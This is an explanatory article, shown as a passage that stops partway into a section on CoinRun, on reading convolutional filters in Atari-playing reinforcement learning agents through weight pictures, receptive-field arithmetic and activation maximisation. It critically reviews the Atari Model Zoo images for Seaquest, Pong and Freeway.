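# Interpretable features in the later convolutional layers of deep reinforcement learning agents

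## What a filter computes, and why first-layer filters are easier to read

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with several layers chooses the actions. Video games are a common test because the score supplies the reward and the screen supplies the input. The agent receives the pixels of each frame, without labels that identify one cluster as a submarine and another as an enemy. If the network distinguishes them, it does so through numbers set during training, and researchers have to work out what it distinguishes from those numbers or from how the network responds.

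Agents that play from pixels usually pass each frame through a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small arrays of learned weights applied at every position of the layer's input. People can often read first-layer filters by drawing their weights as pictures. Filters in later layers, meaning every convolutional layer after the first, are hard to read this way, so researchers synthesise images or collect game frames that activate them, or change the network and watch how play changes. This difference comes from fairly simple arithmetic, and the network that many Atari studies share is small enough to work through by hand.

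### The standard Atari network

Researchers run games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, in an emulator called the Arcade Learning Environment, which offers more than 50 of them. The emulator produces colour frames of 210×160 pixels. Software converts each frame to greyscale, shrinks it to 84×84 pixels and stacks it with the previous three, so the network receives an 84×84×4 block of numbers. The network needs several frames because a single frame shows a ball's position but not its direction.

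Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published the usual network for this input in *Nature* in 2015. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) uses the same layout for all seven learning algorithms it compares. The network has three convolutional layers, then a fully connected layer, in which every unit receives every output of the layer below, and then an output layer. For most of the algorithms, the output layer has one unit for each action the game allows.

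A first-layer filter covers a patch of 8×8 pixels in each of the four frames, so it has 256 weights. To apply it, the network lays it over the top left corner of the input, multiplies every pixel by the weight that lies on it, and adds up the products together with a constant called the bias. It then passes the sum through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces any negative number with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The result is one activation. The network next slides the filter four pixels to the right (the step is the filter's stride) and repeats the sum with the same weights. In symbols, the activation at grid position (p, q) is

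a(p, q) = ReLU( b + Σ w(i, j, t) · x(4p + i, 4q + j, t) ),

where i and j run over the 8×8 patch and t over the four frames. If the network adds no padding around the border, the filter fits in 20 positions across and 20 down, and its 400 activations form a map called a channel. Several studies call a channel a "neuron".

The original network has 32 first-layer filters, which produce 32 channels, and the second layer receives only these channels. Each second-layer filter has a 4×4 array of weights for each of the 32 channels and moves with stride 2. Third-layer filters work the same way on the second layer's 64 channels, with 3×3 arrays and stride 1.

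| Layer | Filter size | Stride | What the filter is applied to | Weights per filter | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8×8 | 4 | 4 grey frames | 256 | 8×8 pixels |
| Second | 4×4 | 2 | 32 channels | 512 | 20×20 pixels |
| Third | 3×3 | 1 | 64 channels | 576 | 36×36 pixels |

The last column gives the receptive field, the patch of the input image that can affect one activation. For the first layer, this is the size of the filter, which is 8 pixels wide. The patches for neighbouring first-layer activations start four pixels apart, so a second-layer filter, which covers four activations in a row, spans 8 + 3×4 = 20 pixels. The patches for neighbouring second-layer activations start 4×2 = 8 pixels apart, so a third-layer filter, which covers three in a row, spans 20 + 2×8 = 36 pixels. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the general rule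 for a network with a single path from input to output. The width of the receptive field is 1 plus a term for each layer, equal to the filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers. Here that is 1 + 7 + 3×4 + 2×8 = 36.

A first-layer activation depends on an 8×8 patch, less than 1% of the 84×84 image, while a third-layer activation depends on a 36×36 patch, about 18% of the image. The software shrinks the original game frame by a factor of about 1.9 in width and 2.5 in height, so the 8×8 patch covers roughly 15×20 pixels of that frame, enough for an edge or a piece of an object. The 36×36 patch covers roughly 69×90 pixels, enough for a whole object and much of what surrounds it.

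The computed size is an upper limit. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that the influence of the pixels follows a bell curve, strong in the middle of the patch and faint towards its edges, so only a fraction of the patch has much effect. An object near the edge of a 36-pixel patch may therefore have little effect on the activation.

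### Why the picture of a first-layer filter is its meaning

Suppose someone asks which input patch excites a first-layer filter most. The question needs a limit on the size of the input, since otherwise doubling every pixel would double the weighted sum. The usual limit is a fixed norm: the squares of the pixel values must add up to a given number, ρ². The bias is the same for every patch and ReLU never reverses an order, so the patch with the greatest weighted sum also gives the greatest activation. That sum is the dot product of the weights w and the patch x, which equals

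w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two when both are treated as long lists of numbers. With both norms fixed, only the angle can vary, and the sum is greatest when the angle is zero. The best patch is then x = ρ w / ‖w‖, the weight array itself up to a change of contrast. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, noted this in the report in which they proposed activation maximisation, the method of optimising an input, usually from random noise, until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. In the first layer the optimisation is unnecessary, because the answer is already stored in the network.

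The same formula gives the filter's response to every other patch. A patch that resembles the weights gives a large sum, a patch unrelated to them gives a sum near zero, and a patch that resembles their negative gives a negative sum, which ReLU turns into zero (leaving the bias aside). The picture and the bias therefore completely describe what the filter computes, not just which input activates it most. Later layers lose this property.

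Real pixels, however, cannot be negative. If each pixel must lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white), the best patch is white wherever the weight is positive and black wherever it is negative. This patch shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes, so it is a poorer guide to the filter than the weights are. Erhan and colleagues tried this kind of constraint when they optimised inputs for networks trained on handwritten digits. They found that the results were worse, and argued that a filter-like picture need not be a valid image.

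### Why the same reading fails one layer up

The weights of a second-layer filter can also be drawn, as 32 small grids of 4×4. Each grid shows how much the filter adds or subtracts when one first-layer channel is active at each position. To understand the filter, a reader must already know what each channel responds to and must consider all 32 grids together. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes this as normal for hidden layers in image networks. First-layer weights connect directly to the colours of the image, while weights in later layers connect one set of unlabelled quantities to another.

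One way to picture a second-layer unit is to combine the pictures of the first-layer filters, weighted by their connections to the unit. If the unit takes twice the output of filter A and subtracts that of filter B, its picture is twice the picture of A minus the picture of B. Erhan and colleagues discuss a version of this method that Honglak Lee and colleagues used in 2008, which keeps only the first-layer filters with the strongest connections to the unit. On a network trained with natural images, it produced what looked like corner detectors. Erhan and colleagues objected that no rule determines how many filters to keep, that the discarded ones may matter, and that the method skips the nonlinear step between the layers.

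A case with two pixels shows how much that last omission can cost. Let x1 and x2 be neighbouring pixels, each between 0 and 1. One first-layer filter has the weights (1, −1) and responds when the left pixel is brighter. Another has the weights (−1, 1) and responds when the right pixel is brighter. A second-layer unit adds the two activations:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1).

| Patch (x1, x2) | ReLU(x1 − x2) | ReLU(x2 − x1) | Output of the unit | Output predicted by multiplied weights |
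|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), bright on the left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1), bright on the right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1), uniformly white | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5), uniformly grey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit computes |x1 − x2|, the absolute difference between the pixels, so it detects edges of either polarity, bright-to-dark or dark-to-bright. Multiplying the weights through gives (1, −1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 0), which wrongly suggests that the unit ignores its input. This calculation leaves out the ReLU, which sets the negative half of each filter's response to zero. Without the ReLU, the negative half of each filter's response would cancel the positive half of the other's.

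Activation maximisation does better here, but its result depends on the starting patch. Gradient ascent changes the input step by step in whatever direction raises the output fastest. If the random starting patch is slightly brighter on the left, only the filter with weights (1, −1) is active, so the output rises as x1 goes up and x2 goes down, and the ascent ends at (1, 0). If the patch is slightly brighter on the right, it ends at (0, 1). Either way, the result shows one edge clearly but gives no indication that the opposite edge would produce an equally high output.

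When running the optimisation from different starts leads to different optima, Erhan and colleagues suggest averaging them, choosing the one with the highest activation, or displaying all of them. In the two-pixel case, the average is (0.5, 0.5), a uniform grey to which the unit does not respond, and the two optima tie for the highest activation, so only displaying both images correctly shows what the unit responds to.

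Voss and colleagues describe units of this sort in InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs. These units detect boundaries between fine texture and smooth surface, whichever side the texture is on, by combining channels that each detect one of the two arrangements. When the researchers multiplied the weights through to a channel two layers back, which strongly influences those intermediate channels, its influence on the boundary detector almost vanished. Fine texture both excites and inhibits the detector, depending on where it lies, and these effects nearly cancel when the weights are summed because they have opposite signs. Voss and colleagues still find multiplied weights useful in other cases, such as showing that one unit combines several colour-sensitive channels to test for the absence of colour at the centre of its patch. The method is therefore a reasonable first check,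 but a result near zero does not prove that the earlier channel has no effect.

It is harder to say how often an optimised image fails to show a second preferred input. Erhan and colleagues started from nine random images for each unit they examined, in small networks trained on digits and on patches of natural photographs. To their surprise, most starts produced roughly the same pattern, even for third-layer units. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) reports the same tendency in later work on image classifiers, but also describes units that respond to quite distinct kinds of picture, such as a face unit that fires for both humans and lions. Agreement between random starts is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a single preferred input, since nearly all the starts may lead to one optimum even if others exist. Cadena, Weis and colleagues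 (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, address this by searching for a batch of images at once, each of which must excite the unit while differing as much as possible from the rest.

### First-layer filters in Atari agents

The picture of a first-layer filter is mathematically guaranteed to be accurate, but a person may not recognise anything in it. In networks trained to classify photographs, people usually do, because nearly all of these networks develop filters that resemble short stripes or edges at various angles. Such and colleagues asked whether the same filters appear when the only training signal is a game score.

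Their collection covers 55 Atari games, with at least three independent training runs for each algorithm they trained. Five of the seven algorithms learn by following gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect a training objective. Of these, DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X learn to estimate the future reward of each action, while A2C and IMPALA adjust the probabilities of the actions more directly. The other two, an evolution strategy and a genetic algorithm, change the weights at random and favour the changes that score well.

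Agents trained with gradients sometimes learn filters that look like edge detectors, but Such and colleagues never found them as crisp as those in image classifiers. They suggest this is because Atari screens lack the visual complexity of natural images. This is plausible, since distinguishing many angles and widths of stripe would help little in a game drawn in flat blocks of colour, but they did not test it, for example by training the same network on richer scenes.

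The structure of the filters also correlates with performance in the game. In *Venture*, where DQN and A2C often fail to learn, their filters look much more like random numbers, and this held across runs. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) reports the same association between spatial structure and performance, and introduces numerical measures of structure so that the comparison doesn't rely only on visual inspection.

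The evolved agents' filters are less regular, even in games where they score about as well as the agents trained with gradients. An agent can therefore play competently with first-layer filters in which a person sees no pattern. One likely reason is how the weights change during training. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the pixel beneath it, and neighbouring pixels in a game frame are mostly alike, so neighbouring weights receive similar updates and smooth patterns build up. Random perturbation changes each weight independently, so filters can remain irregular as long as this doesn't lower the score. Such and colleagues did not examine this explanation, and draw only the broader conclusion that the two families of methods learn in qualitatively different ways.

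Each filter has a separate 8×8 array for each of the four frames, so its picture also has a time dimension. Uber's *Creating a Zoo of Atari-Playing Agents* (2019), an account of the project for general readers, shows it as a row of four small images, from the oldest frame to the present one. In agents trained with gradients, the four images often show the same pattern, fainter in the older frames. Such and colleagues measured this by averaging the absolute weights for each frame over a sample of games, with three runs per algorithm, and dividing by the average for the present frame. The older frames had smaller weights in DQN, Rainbow, Ape-X and A2C, but the evolved agents showed no visible preference for recent frames. The evolution strategy included a penalty on large weights, so such a penalty cannot by itself explain the fading. Such and colleagues suggest that present observations have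 more influence on the gradients of the reward.

They then checked whether these weights were related to how an agent plays. For DQN, they ranked all 55 games by the ratio of the average weight on the three past frames to the average weight on the present one. Christoph Dann and colleagues had earlier used a more elaborate measure, based on information theory, to identify eight games in which DQN's actions depend on memory. Among the games that both studies covered, three of the top four in the ranking were in that group of eight, as were six of the top twelve. A random choice of twelve games from the 49 in the earlier study would include about two of the eight. This is a modest result about whole networks and does not interpret any single filter, but it shows that first-layer weights can carry information about behaviour that other methods can confirm.

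Such and colleagues also ran activation maximisation on three first-layer filters from each of two *Seaquest* agents, DQN and Rainbow, and the synthesised images again looked like edge detectors. For a linear filter, the optimisation should return something close to the weights, so the agreement mainly confirms that the optimiser works and adds little independent evidence about the filters.

The function of two further filters, from a Rainbow agent playing the same game, was less obvious. In *Seaquest* the player steers a submarine, shoots at fish and must surface for oxygen. Such and colleagues searched recorded play for the image patches that activated each filter most strongly. For one filter, the strongest patch was always in the same place on the screen. They interpret this filter as a location anchor, a fixed point that later filters could use to work out where other things are. They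 also say that some first-layer filters detect the edges of the screen. For the other filter, the strongest patches contained blinking objects. These were the submarine, which can blink before its oxygen runs out, and the oxygen meter, which blinks when oxygen is low.

Neither interpretation follows from the weights alone. A convolutional filter has the same weights at every position and no information about where on the screen it is being applied. If it responds most strongly in one place, the game must always draw something there that matches the weights better than anything else on the screen, or the border of the input must have an effect. The anchor therefore depends on both the filter and *Seaquest*, and the same weights might mark no fixed place in another game. For the blinking filter, the weights perhaps support part of the interpretation. Weights of opposite sign in successive frames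 subtract one frame from another, so such a filter responds to change. The connection with oxygen can't be read from the weights, because it depends on which objects in the game blink.

The evidence for both labels is also thin. Such and colleagues illustrate each filter with three patches from one agent. They say later filters may use the anchor, but they did not test whether any do. They also call the blinking filter an oxygen detector, which the patches don't establish, since a filter that responds to anything that flickers would produce the same examples.

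## Images synthesised for later-layer filters in Atari agents

A drawing of a third-layer filter's weights explains very little, but researchers can still calculate how strongly the filter responds to an input and how that response would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Activation maximisation needs only these two quantities, so it works at any depth. In 2018, Such and colleagues applied it to the later layers of Atari agents and published images for the games *Seaquest*, *Pong* and *Freeway*.

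### From random noise to a synthesised input

Such and colleagues took trained DQN and Rainbow Atari agents from Dopamine, a public software package. They loaded the networks into Lucid, an open-source visualisation library that researchers mostly use on image classifiers.

The search starts from four 84×84 frames of random noise. The program passes the frames through the network and records the activation of the chosen unit. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, then gives the derivative of this activation with respect to every pixel. The program keeps the weights fixed and moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, then repeats the process with the altered frames. It stops when the activation reaches a chosen level or after a set number of steps.

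Nguyen and colleagues write the general objective as a(x) − R(x), where a(x) is the activation for input x and R(x) is a regulariser, a penalty on inputs that look wrong in some specified way. Such and colleagues describe their version in words. They shifted the input randomly by a few pixels during the search, which they call jitter, and for some images they added two penalties. Written out, the search looks for the x that maximises

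J(x) = E[ a(shift(x, τ)) ] − λ₁ Σ |xᵢ| − λ₂ TV(x).

Here τ is the random shift, E is the average over shifts, the sum runs over all pixels, and TV is the total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. For most of the images both were zero, and jitter was the only regulariser. The program does not compute the average over shifts. It draws a new τ at each step and updates the frames by

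x ← x + ε · ∂/∂x [ a(shift(x, τ)) − λ₁ Σ |xᵢ| − λ₂ TV(x) ],

where ε is the step size. The core of the method has changed little since: *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still gives the same objective and the same gradient step, without the penalties.

The objective does not specify what a(x) should be for a convolutional filter, which has one activation per position. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, distinguish between exciting the filter at a single position and exciting its whole channel. Without padding, a third-layer filter in the standard network has 7×7 positions, each with a receptive field of 36×36 pixels. If the target is a single position, pixels outside its receptive field have zero gradient, so maximising the activation does not change them. Every pixel contributes when the target is the whole channel, and the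 search can raise the total by repeating the pattern that excites the filter wherever it fits.

Such and colleagues do not specify which target they used, but the image that Uber shows for a submarine-detecting channel in an Ape-X agent is tiled with submarine-like blobs, as a whole-channel target would produce. In an image of this kind, the number and arrangement of objects reveal little about the game. A screen full of submarines means that the filter responds to something submarine-like at each position, not that it responds more strongly to groups of them.

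### What each regulariser suppresses

Without a regulariser, optimising an image to excite a unit usually produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but resembles nothing. Olah and colleagues trace an important part of this noise to layers that skip pixels, though they do not claim to understand it fully. When a filter moves more than one pixel at a time, the gradients passed back through it form a checkerboard, with some pixels receiving larger updates than their neighbours. The first two layers of the standard Atari network have strides of 4 and 2, so the pattern can repeat every 8 pixels.

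Jitter works against patterns that depend on exact alignment with this grid. A texture that excites the filter only when it starts at one particular pixel stops doing so when the frames move by one or two pixels, but a larger shape still excites it. Over many steps, the shape accumulates and the texture cancels out. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, found that jitter gave larger and crisper structures in an image classifier. In an Atari agent, jitter should leave motion intact as long as all four frames shift together. It also hides any preference for an exact position, which matters little for a convolutional filter away from the screen's edge but could matter for units deeper in the network.

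Total variation targets noise more directly. In the form that Mahendran and Vedaldi use, leaving out constants, it is

TV(x) = Σ [ (x(u+1, v, t) − x(u, v, t))² + (x(u, v+1, t) − x(u, v, t))² ]^(β/2),

where u and v are the pixel's coordinates, t is the frame, and β is an exponent that the user sets. A row of pixels that alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has four jumps of size 1 and costs 4. A row with a single jump from 0 to 1 costs only 1, so the penalty favours flat areas with few boundaries. With β = 1, spreading that jump over four steps of 0.25 costs the same, 4 × 0.25 = 1. With β = 2 it costs 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, so the search prefers a gradual slope to a sharp edge. Mahendran and Vedaldi saw this in their own images, where β = 1 left isolated spikes and higher values removed them at the price of blur.

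This penalty favours flat areas, which is reasonable for Atari games because they contain flat blocks of colour. But it can distort the games' small, hard-edged objects. With β = 1, a single white pixel on black adds about 3.4 to the penalty, while a 10×10 white block adds about 39, or 0.4 per pixel. A small object such as the ball in *Pong* therefore incurs a large penalty relative to its area, and weighting the penalty heavily could erase the object or make it swell. The formula compares only pixels within the same frame, so it does not restrict how much the picture changes from one frame to the next.

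The other penalty, λ₁ Σ |xᵢ|, is the L1 norm of the input. It pulls every pixel towards zero with the same force, regardless of its brightness, so a pixel stays nonzero only where the activation's gradient is strong enough to balance that force. Such et al. used it to remove pixels that did not contribute to the activation, such as noise left over from the start of the optimisation. It also removes pixels with a small but real influence, so the cleaned image shows only those that strongly affect the filter's activation.

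None of these terms necessarily limits how bright the image becomes. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that in a network without normalisation layers, which rescale the activations, a greater range of pixel values produces proportionally greater activations. The Atari network has no such layers, so with zero biases, doubling every pixel would double the activation. The L1 penalty and total variation with β = 1 would also double, so J(x) would double and no finite image would be the best. A search of this kind needs a limit on either pixel values or the number of steps. Such and colleagues do not mention either limit when describing the method, or give the strengths of the two penalties.

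### Third-layer filters in *Seaquest*

Such and colleagues published images for 24 units beyond the first layer. Sixteen of these are third-layer filters, and none is a second-layer filter.

| Game | Layer | Units shown | Reading of the images | Game frames reported for the same units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seaquest* | Third convolutional | 4 DQN, 4 Rainbow | Kinds of object, combinations of objects, blinking | For two Rainbow filters |
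| *Pong* | Third convolutional | 4 DQN, 4 Rainbow | Vertical lines, ball-like spots | None |
| *Freeway* | First fully connected | 3 DQN, 3 Rainbow | Lanes, in one Rainbow unit | None |
| *Seaquest* | Output | 1 DQN, 1 Rainbow | Submarine position and seabed, in Rainbow only | None |

In *Seaquest* they examined the first four filters of the third layer in each network. They thought both networks responded to particular styles of object, combinations of objects, and features of animation such as blinking. These features are more complex than the edge-like images for the first layer, which fits the third layer's larger receptive field. The description is loose, however, because "particular styles of object" does not identify the objects and could apply to many images made of small blobs.

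Of the synthesised inputs, the one for Rainbow's first filter best matches real play. It contains objects that blink, appearing in only some of the four frames. When Such and colleagues searched recorded games for the patches that most activated the filter, they found the submarine blinking, about to explode because it had run out of oxygen.

The recorded patches show that the object is a submarine, which was not clear from the synthesised frames alone. But the submarine has other properties besides blinking, and any of them might have caused the response. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation helps to separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause in real data. Here, optimisation started from noise and produced blinking objects, which is some evidence that the change between frames drives the filter.

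Blinking in a synthesised input is still ambiguous, because the search treats the four frames as unrelated pictures. A filter that subtracts the previous frame from the current one at some pixel responds most strongly when that pixel was dark and is now bright. In a game, this happens when an object blinks on or moves into that place. A motion filter could therefore produce frames that look like blinking, and the total variation penalty would not discourage this. For Rainbow's first filter, the recorded patches favour blinking. For the other filters whose images seemed to show animation, there are no published patches that could settle the question.

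The image synthesised for Rainbow's third filter was unclear to Such and colleagues. They could interpret the filter only tentatively, after a search through recorded frames showed that it responded most when the submarine was near the top border of the water. This situation matters in the game because the player has to surface for oxygen. The top of the water is always on the screen, so the submarine's arrival probably contributes to the response. It is harder to tell whether the border also contributes, because the filter might respond to the submarine and the border together, or to the submarine against the colours found at that height. Moving the submarine or erasing the border in a recorded frame would help to distinguish these cases, but the study does not report such an edit.

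One filter responds strongly to a blinking submarine and another to a submarine near the surface. Both have some connection with oxygen, but these responses do not show that Rainbow represents the danger of suffocation. A Rainbow agent also had the first-layer filter for blinking objects, which could provide the third-layer one's input, but Such and colleagues did not trace the connections between them.

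### Third-layer filters in *Pong*

*Pong* has far fewer objects: two paddles, which are vertical bars, and a ball. The images for the first four third-layer filters of DQN and Rainbow contain vertical lines and smaller spots that look like balls. The two networks seem to have learned similar features.

The images suggest that some filters detect paddles and others detect the ball, but this interpretation rests only on resemblance, because Such and colleagues report no recorded patches for these filters. They call the appearances evocative and say that further work is needed to ground them. Simple shapes resemble many things, and a filter that combines first-layer detectors of vertical edges would produce vertical lines whether or not it distinguishes a paddle from the edge of the playing field. Any filter that favours a bright centre with a darker surround responds most strongly to a spot.

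The similarity between DQN and Rainbow also has more than one possible explanation. Both networks were trained on the same game, and their convolutional layers have the same layout, so they may well have learned similar filters. But the same software and the same kinds of penalty also shaped both sets of images. In discussing comparisons between networks, Nguyen and colleagues warn that a regulariser may suit one network better than another, and that different networks often need different settings to give good images. The shared layout removes part of this problem. Images from an untrained network with the same layout and settings would have removed more of it, since any lines and spots in them could not have come from learning to play. The study included random filters in its first-layer comparison but shows no such control for the synthesised inputs.

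### Units beyond the convolutional layers

Such and colleagues also synthesised inputs for the fully connected units after the third convolutional layer. These units are a useful comparison with filters because they receive the whole screen. Unlike a filter, each unit has a separate weight for each position in each channel, so its preferred input can show different things in different places.

*Freeway* has an easily recognised layout, in which the player guides a chicken across several lanes of traffic. Of the first three units in Rainbow's first fully connected layer, one produced an image that appeared to capture the lanes. The other two received no interpretation, nor did any of the three DQN units. This doesn't show that Rainbow's units are easier to interpret, because if exactly one of the six units is interpretable and the algorithm makes no difference, the chance that it belongs to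 Rainbow is one half.

The contrast was sharper at the output layer in *Seaquest*. The input that excited Rainbow's first output unit seemed to show the position of the submarine and the seabed. For DQN, Such and colleagues found nothing comparable, whether they maximised or minimised its outputs. However, the output units of the two networks represent different quantities.

Each DQN output, Q(s, a), is an estimate of the average return after taking action a in state s, where the return is the sum of future rewards with later rewards discounted. Rainbow includes a method called C51, which estimates a probability distribution over returns. For each action it has many outputs, one for each of a fixed set of possible returns vᵢ, and these outputs give the probabilities pᵢ. The average return follows from them:

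Q(s, a) = Σ pᵢ(s, a) · vᵢ.

Suppose the possible returns are 0, 10 and 20. In one state the agent is equally likely to die at once or do very well, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0 and 0.5. In another a moderate score is certain, so they are 0, 1 and 0. The average return is 10 in both states, so a DQN that estimated it correctly would give the same output for both. C51's first output, the probability of a return of 0, would be 0.5 in the first state and 0 in the second.

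Rainbow's first output represents a low return, so the image synthesised for it is in effect a screen for which the network assigns a high probability to a low return. The image synthesised for DQN is a screen with a high estimated average return, or a low one if the search minimises the output. Minimising DQN's output is the closest match to the Rainbow target, but that image was not readable either. Whether the search targets good or bad outcomes therefore cannot fully explain the contrast between the two agents' images.

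One plausible explanation is that a specific outcome has a more specific appearance than an average does. Many kinds of screen can lower an average slightly, and a search that combines them may produce a blurred image. DQN's outputs also tend to rise and fall together, because a promising state is promising whichever action comes next. Nguyen and colleagues note that maximising one unit in a layer can raise others as much or more, in which case the image does not show what is distinctive about the chosen unit. An image for one DQN action may therefore mostly show a good situation and little about the action itself.

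The probabilities in C51 bring a complication of their own. They come from a softmax function, which turns raw scores zᵢ, called logits, into probabilities that add up to 1: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The derivative that guides the search is then

∂pᵢ/∂x = pᵢ ( ∂zᵢ/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂x ).

Because of the second term in the brackets, the search can raise pᵢ by lowering the other scores. Olah and colleagues report that in image classifiers the easiest way to make the target probable is often to make the alternatives unlikely. In *Seaquest*, a screen could make a low return probable because it lacks anything that predicts points, and the objects a person sees in it might have little to do with the output. The seabed should be interpreted with particular caution because it appears in both good and bad states. This concern is weaker if the search maximised the logit instead of the probability, but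 Such and colleagues do not make clear which they used.

Rainbow also combines several other improvements to DQN and usually scores higher, so its earlier layers may have learned better features. A fairer comparison would synthesise inputs for Rainbow's average return, Σ pᵢvᵢ, which has the same meaning as a DQN output. If that image was also readable, the form of the output would not explain the difference from DQN.

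### Limits of the design

Such and colleagues presented these images as initial results that show what their software can do. The design is adequate for that purpose, but much less so for supporting a general claim about later layers. The third layer of the standard network has 64 filters, so the two networks in each of the two games have 256 in total, and Such and colleagues show 16 of them. Taking the first four filters in each network was sensible, because their order is arbitrary and this kept anyone from picking the most attractive ones. However, they took the networks from what they call a representative run of each algorithm, without stating what made a run representative. They also did not report whether other runs, or other random starts for the same filter, gave similar images.

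The regularisation is a more serious problem. For the third-layer images in *Seaquest*, the researchers adjusted settings such as the total-variation penalty by hand to improve image quality. Some adjustment is unavoidable, since the unregularised result is usually noise. But a person who knows the game will tend to prefer images that contain something from it, and will keep the settings that produced them. The total-variation penalty also favours flat patches, which look like Atari objects. Part of the resemblance between the images and the game may therefore come from the procedure. Choosing the settings on one set of filters and applying them unchanged to another would have reduced this risk.

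The study did not count how many filters a person could interpret. It describes several of the 16 only as a group. Of the two it discusses individually, one was partly interpretable and the other could not be interpreted until recorded frames helped. A count would need a rule for deciding when an interpretation succeeds. For example, people who had not seen the recorded patches could try to match each synthesised input to the patches that excite the same filter, and their score could be compared with guessing.

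In its account of the project, Uber concedes that each kind of evidence would be anecdotal alone, but argues that combining several gives confidence. This is reasonable, because synthesised inputs and recorded patches have different weaknesses, so agreement between them makes an accidental resemblance less likely. But both show only what excites a filter, not what the rest of the network does with its output. A filter could reliably detect blinking submarines and still have no influence on the agent's actions. Testing for that influence requires changing the network, for example by setting the filter's output to zero during play, and Such and colleagues reported no test of this kind for these filters.

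*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why that omission matters. It examines a *Pong* agent whose convolutional filters kept their random initial weights throughout training. The agent still reached expert scores, with only three active units in its first fully connected layer. One of these units carried almost no information about which action the agent would choose. Its Fisher ratio, which measures how well a unit's activations separate the actions, was 0.014, compared with 0.724 and 0.801 for the other two. Yet disabling that unit cut the score from +19.4 to +7.4.

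The unit's activation was correlated with the agent's value estimate, and the study labels it a value encoder. Since the ratio measures each unit separately, it could also miss a contribution that the unit makes in combination with the other two. Either way, a description of what the unit responds to would have been a poor guide to its importance. At least one agent also played *Pong* well without learning any convolutional filters. This weakens a possible argument for the paddle and ball interpretation, that a network must learn convolutional detectors for these objects to play well.

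### Later work on Atari agents

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no repetition of the synthesised-image experiments on Atari agents, but it did find studies that examine such agents by other means. *Local Reinforcement Learning with Action-Conditioned Root Mean Squared Q-Functions* (2025) compares activations across situations in *Breakout*, where the player moves a paddle to return a ball. The network receives a candidate action along with the state, and the study displays the 20 units with the highest average activity in the network's first layer. When the ball approached from one side, units responded more strongly to the action that would move the paddle towards it. Over 100 states, most of the units responded about equally to both actions, and a few appeared more specialised.

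*ReShap* (2026) displays the 16 feature values that a convolutional network computes for each of ten states in *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Road Runner*, together with the action taken. It then uses these values as inputs to simpler models such as decision trees. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) builds a more interpretable feature extractor into a data-efficient version of Rainbow. That search therefore found no published check of the 2018 images on more filters and more runs, although Such and colleagues released the notebooks that generate the images.

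## Attempts to obtain clearer synthesised images

The Atari images of 2018 were at best partly readable, and a 2020 attempt on a different game was less successful. A team of researchers applied activation maximisation to an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the player avoids saws and enemies and collects a coin at the end of each level. The agent failed only about one level in 200, so the images were not poor simply because it had learned little.

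### Clouds of colour in CoinRun

The network receives a single 64×64 colour image. The game software draws the player's speed in the top left corner, so the network needs no earlier frames, and a synthesised input is one picture instead of four. The network has five convolutional layers, and the team compared synthesised images for the first and third. If the filters move one pixel at a time, a third-layer activation depends on a patch 1 + 6 + 1 + 4×2 + 4×2 = 24 pixels wide. The terms after the first 1 come from a filter 7 pixels wide, a step that merges 2×2 blocks of activations, and two filters of width 5. The patch covers 14% of the image, close to the 18% for the third layer of the Atari network.

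The team had designed the network partly to make it easier to interpret. The 2×2 blocks do not overlap, which avoids the uneven gradients that cause checkerboard noise. The team also chose the formula that merges the blocks to keep gradients smooth. These choices largely removed one known cause of bad images.

For comparison, the team ran the same procedure on the photograph classifier GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). In each network they took the first three channels of a layer and maximised the activation at the centre of the map. The two networks' first-layer images were comparable. Images from an intermediate layer showed recognisable patterns for the classifier but featureless clouds of colour for the CoinRun agent. The first-layer result suggests that the optimiser was working, although in that layer it only had to recover something close to the filters' weights.

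The team then tried to make the images clearer by changing how far they shifted the picture between steps. The original limit was 8 pixels, and they tried larger and smaller limits. Researchers working on classifiers often rotate and rescale the picture as well, but the team considered this less suitable for a game whose frames always have the same orientation and scale.

They also noticed that the middle of the clouds tended towards extreme colours, the eight in which red, green and blue are each at their minimum or maximum. To discourage these, they subtracted a penalty on the squared activations of the first layer. The region of extreme colours shrank, but nothing recognisable appeared in its place.

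Single channels may also have been the wrong target, so the team tried to excite weighted combinations of channels and also used the caricature objective. This objective starts from a reference image r and searches for an image x that maximises A(x) · A(r), where A gives the layer's activations. It rewards x for exciting the same channels as r, but more strongly. In classifiers it is often one of the easiest objectives to get working, but it didn't help here.

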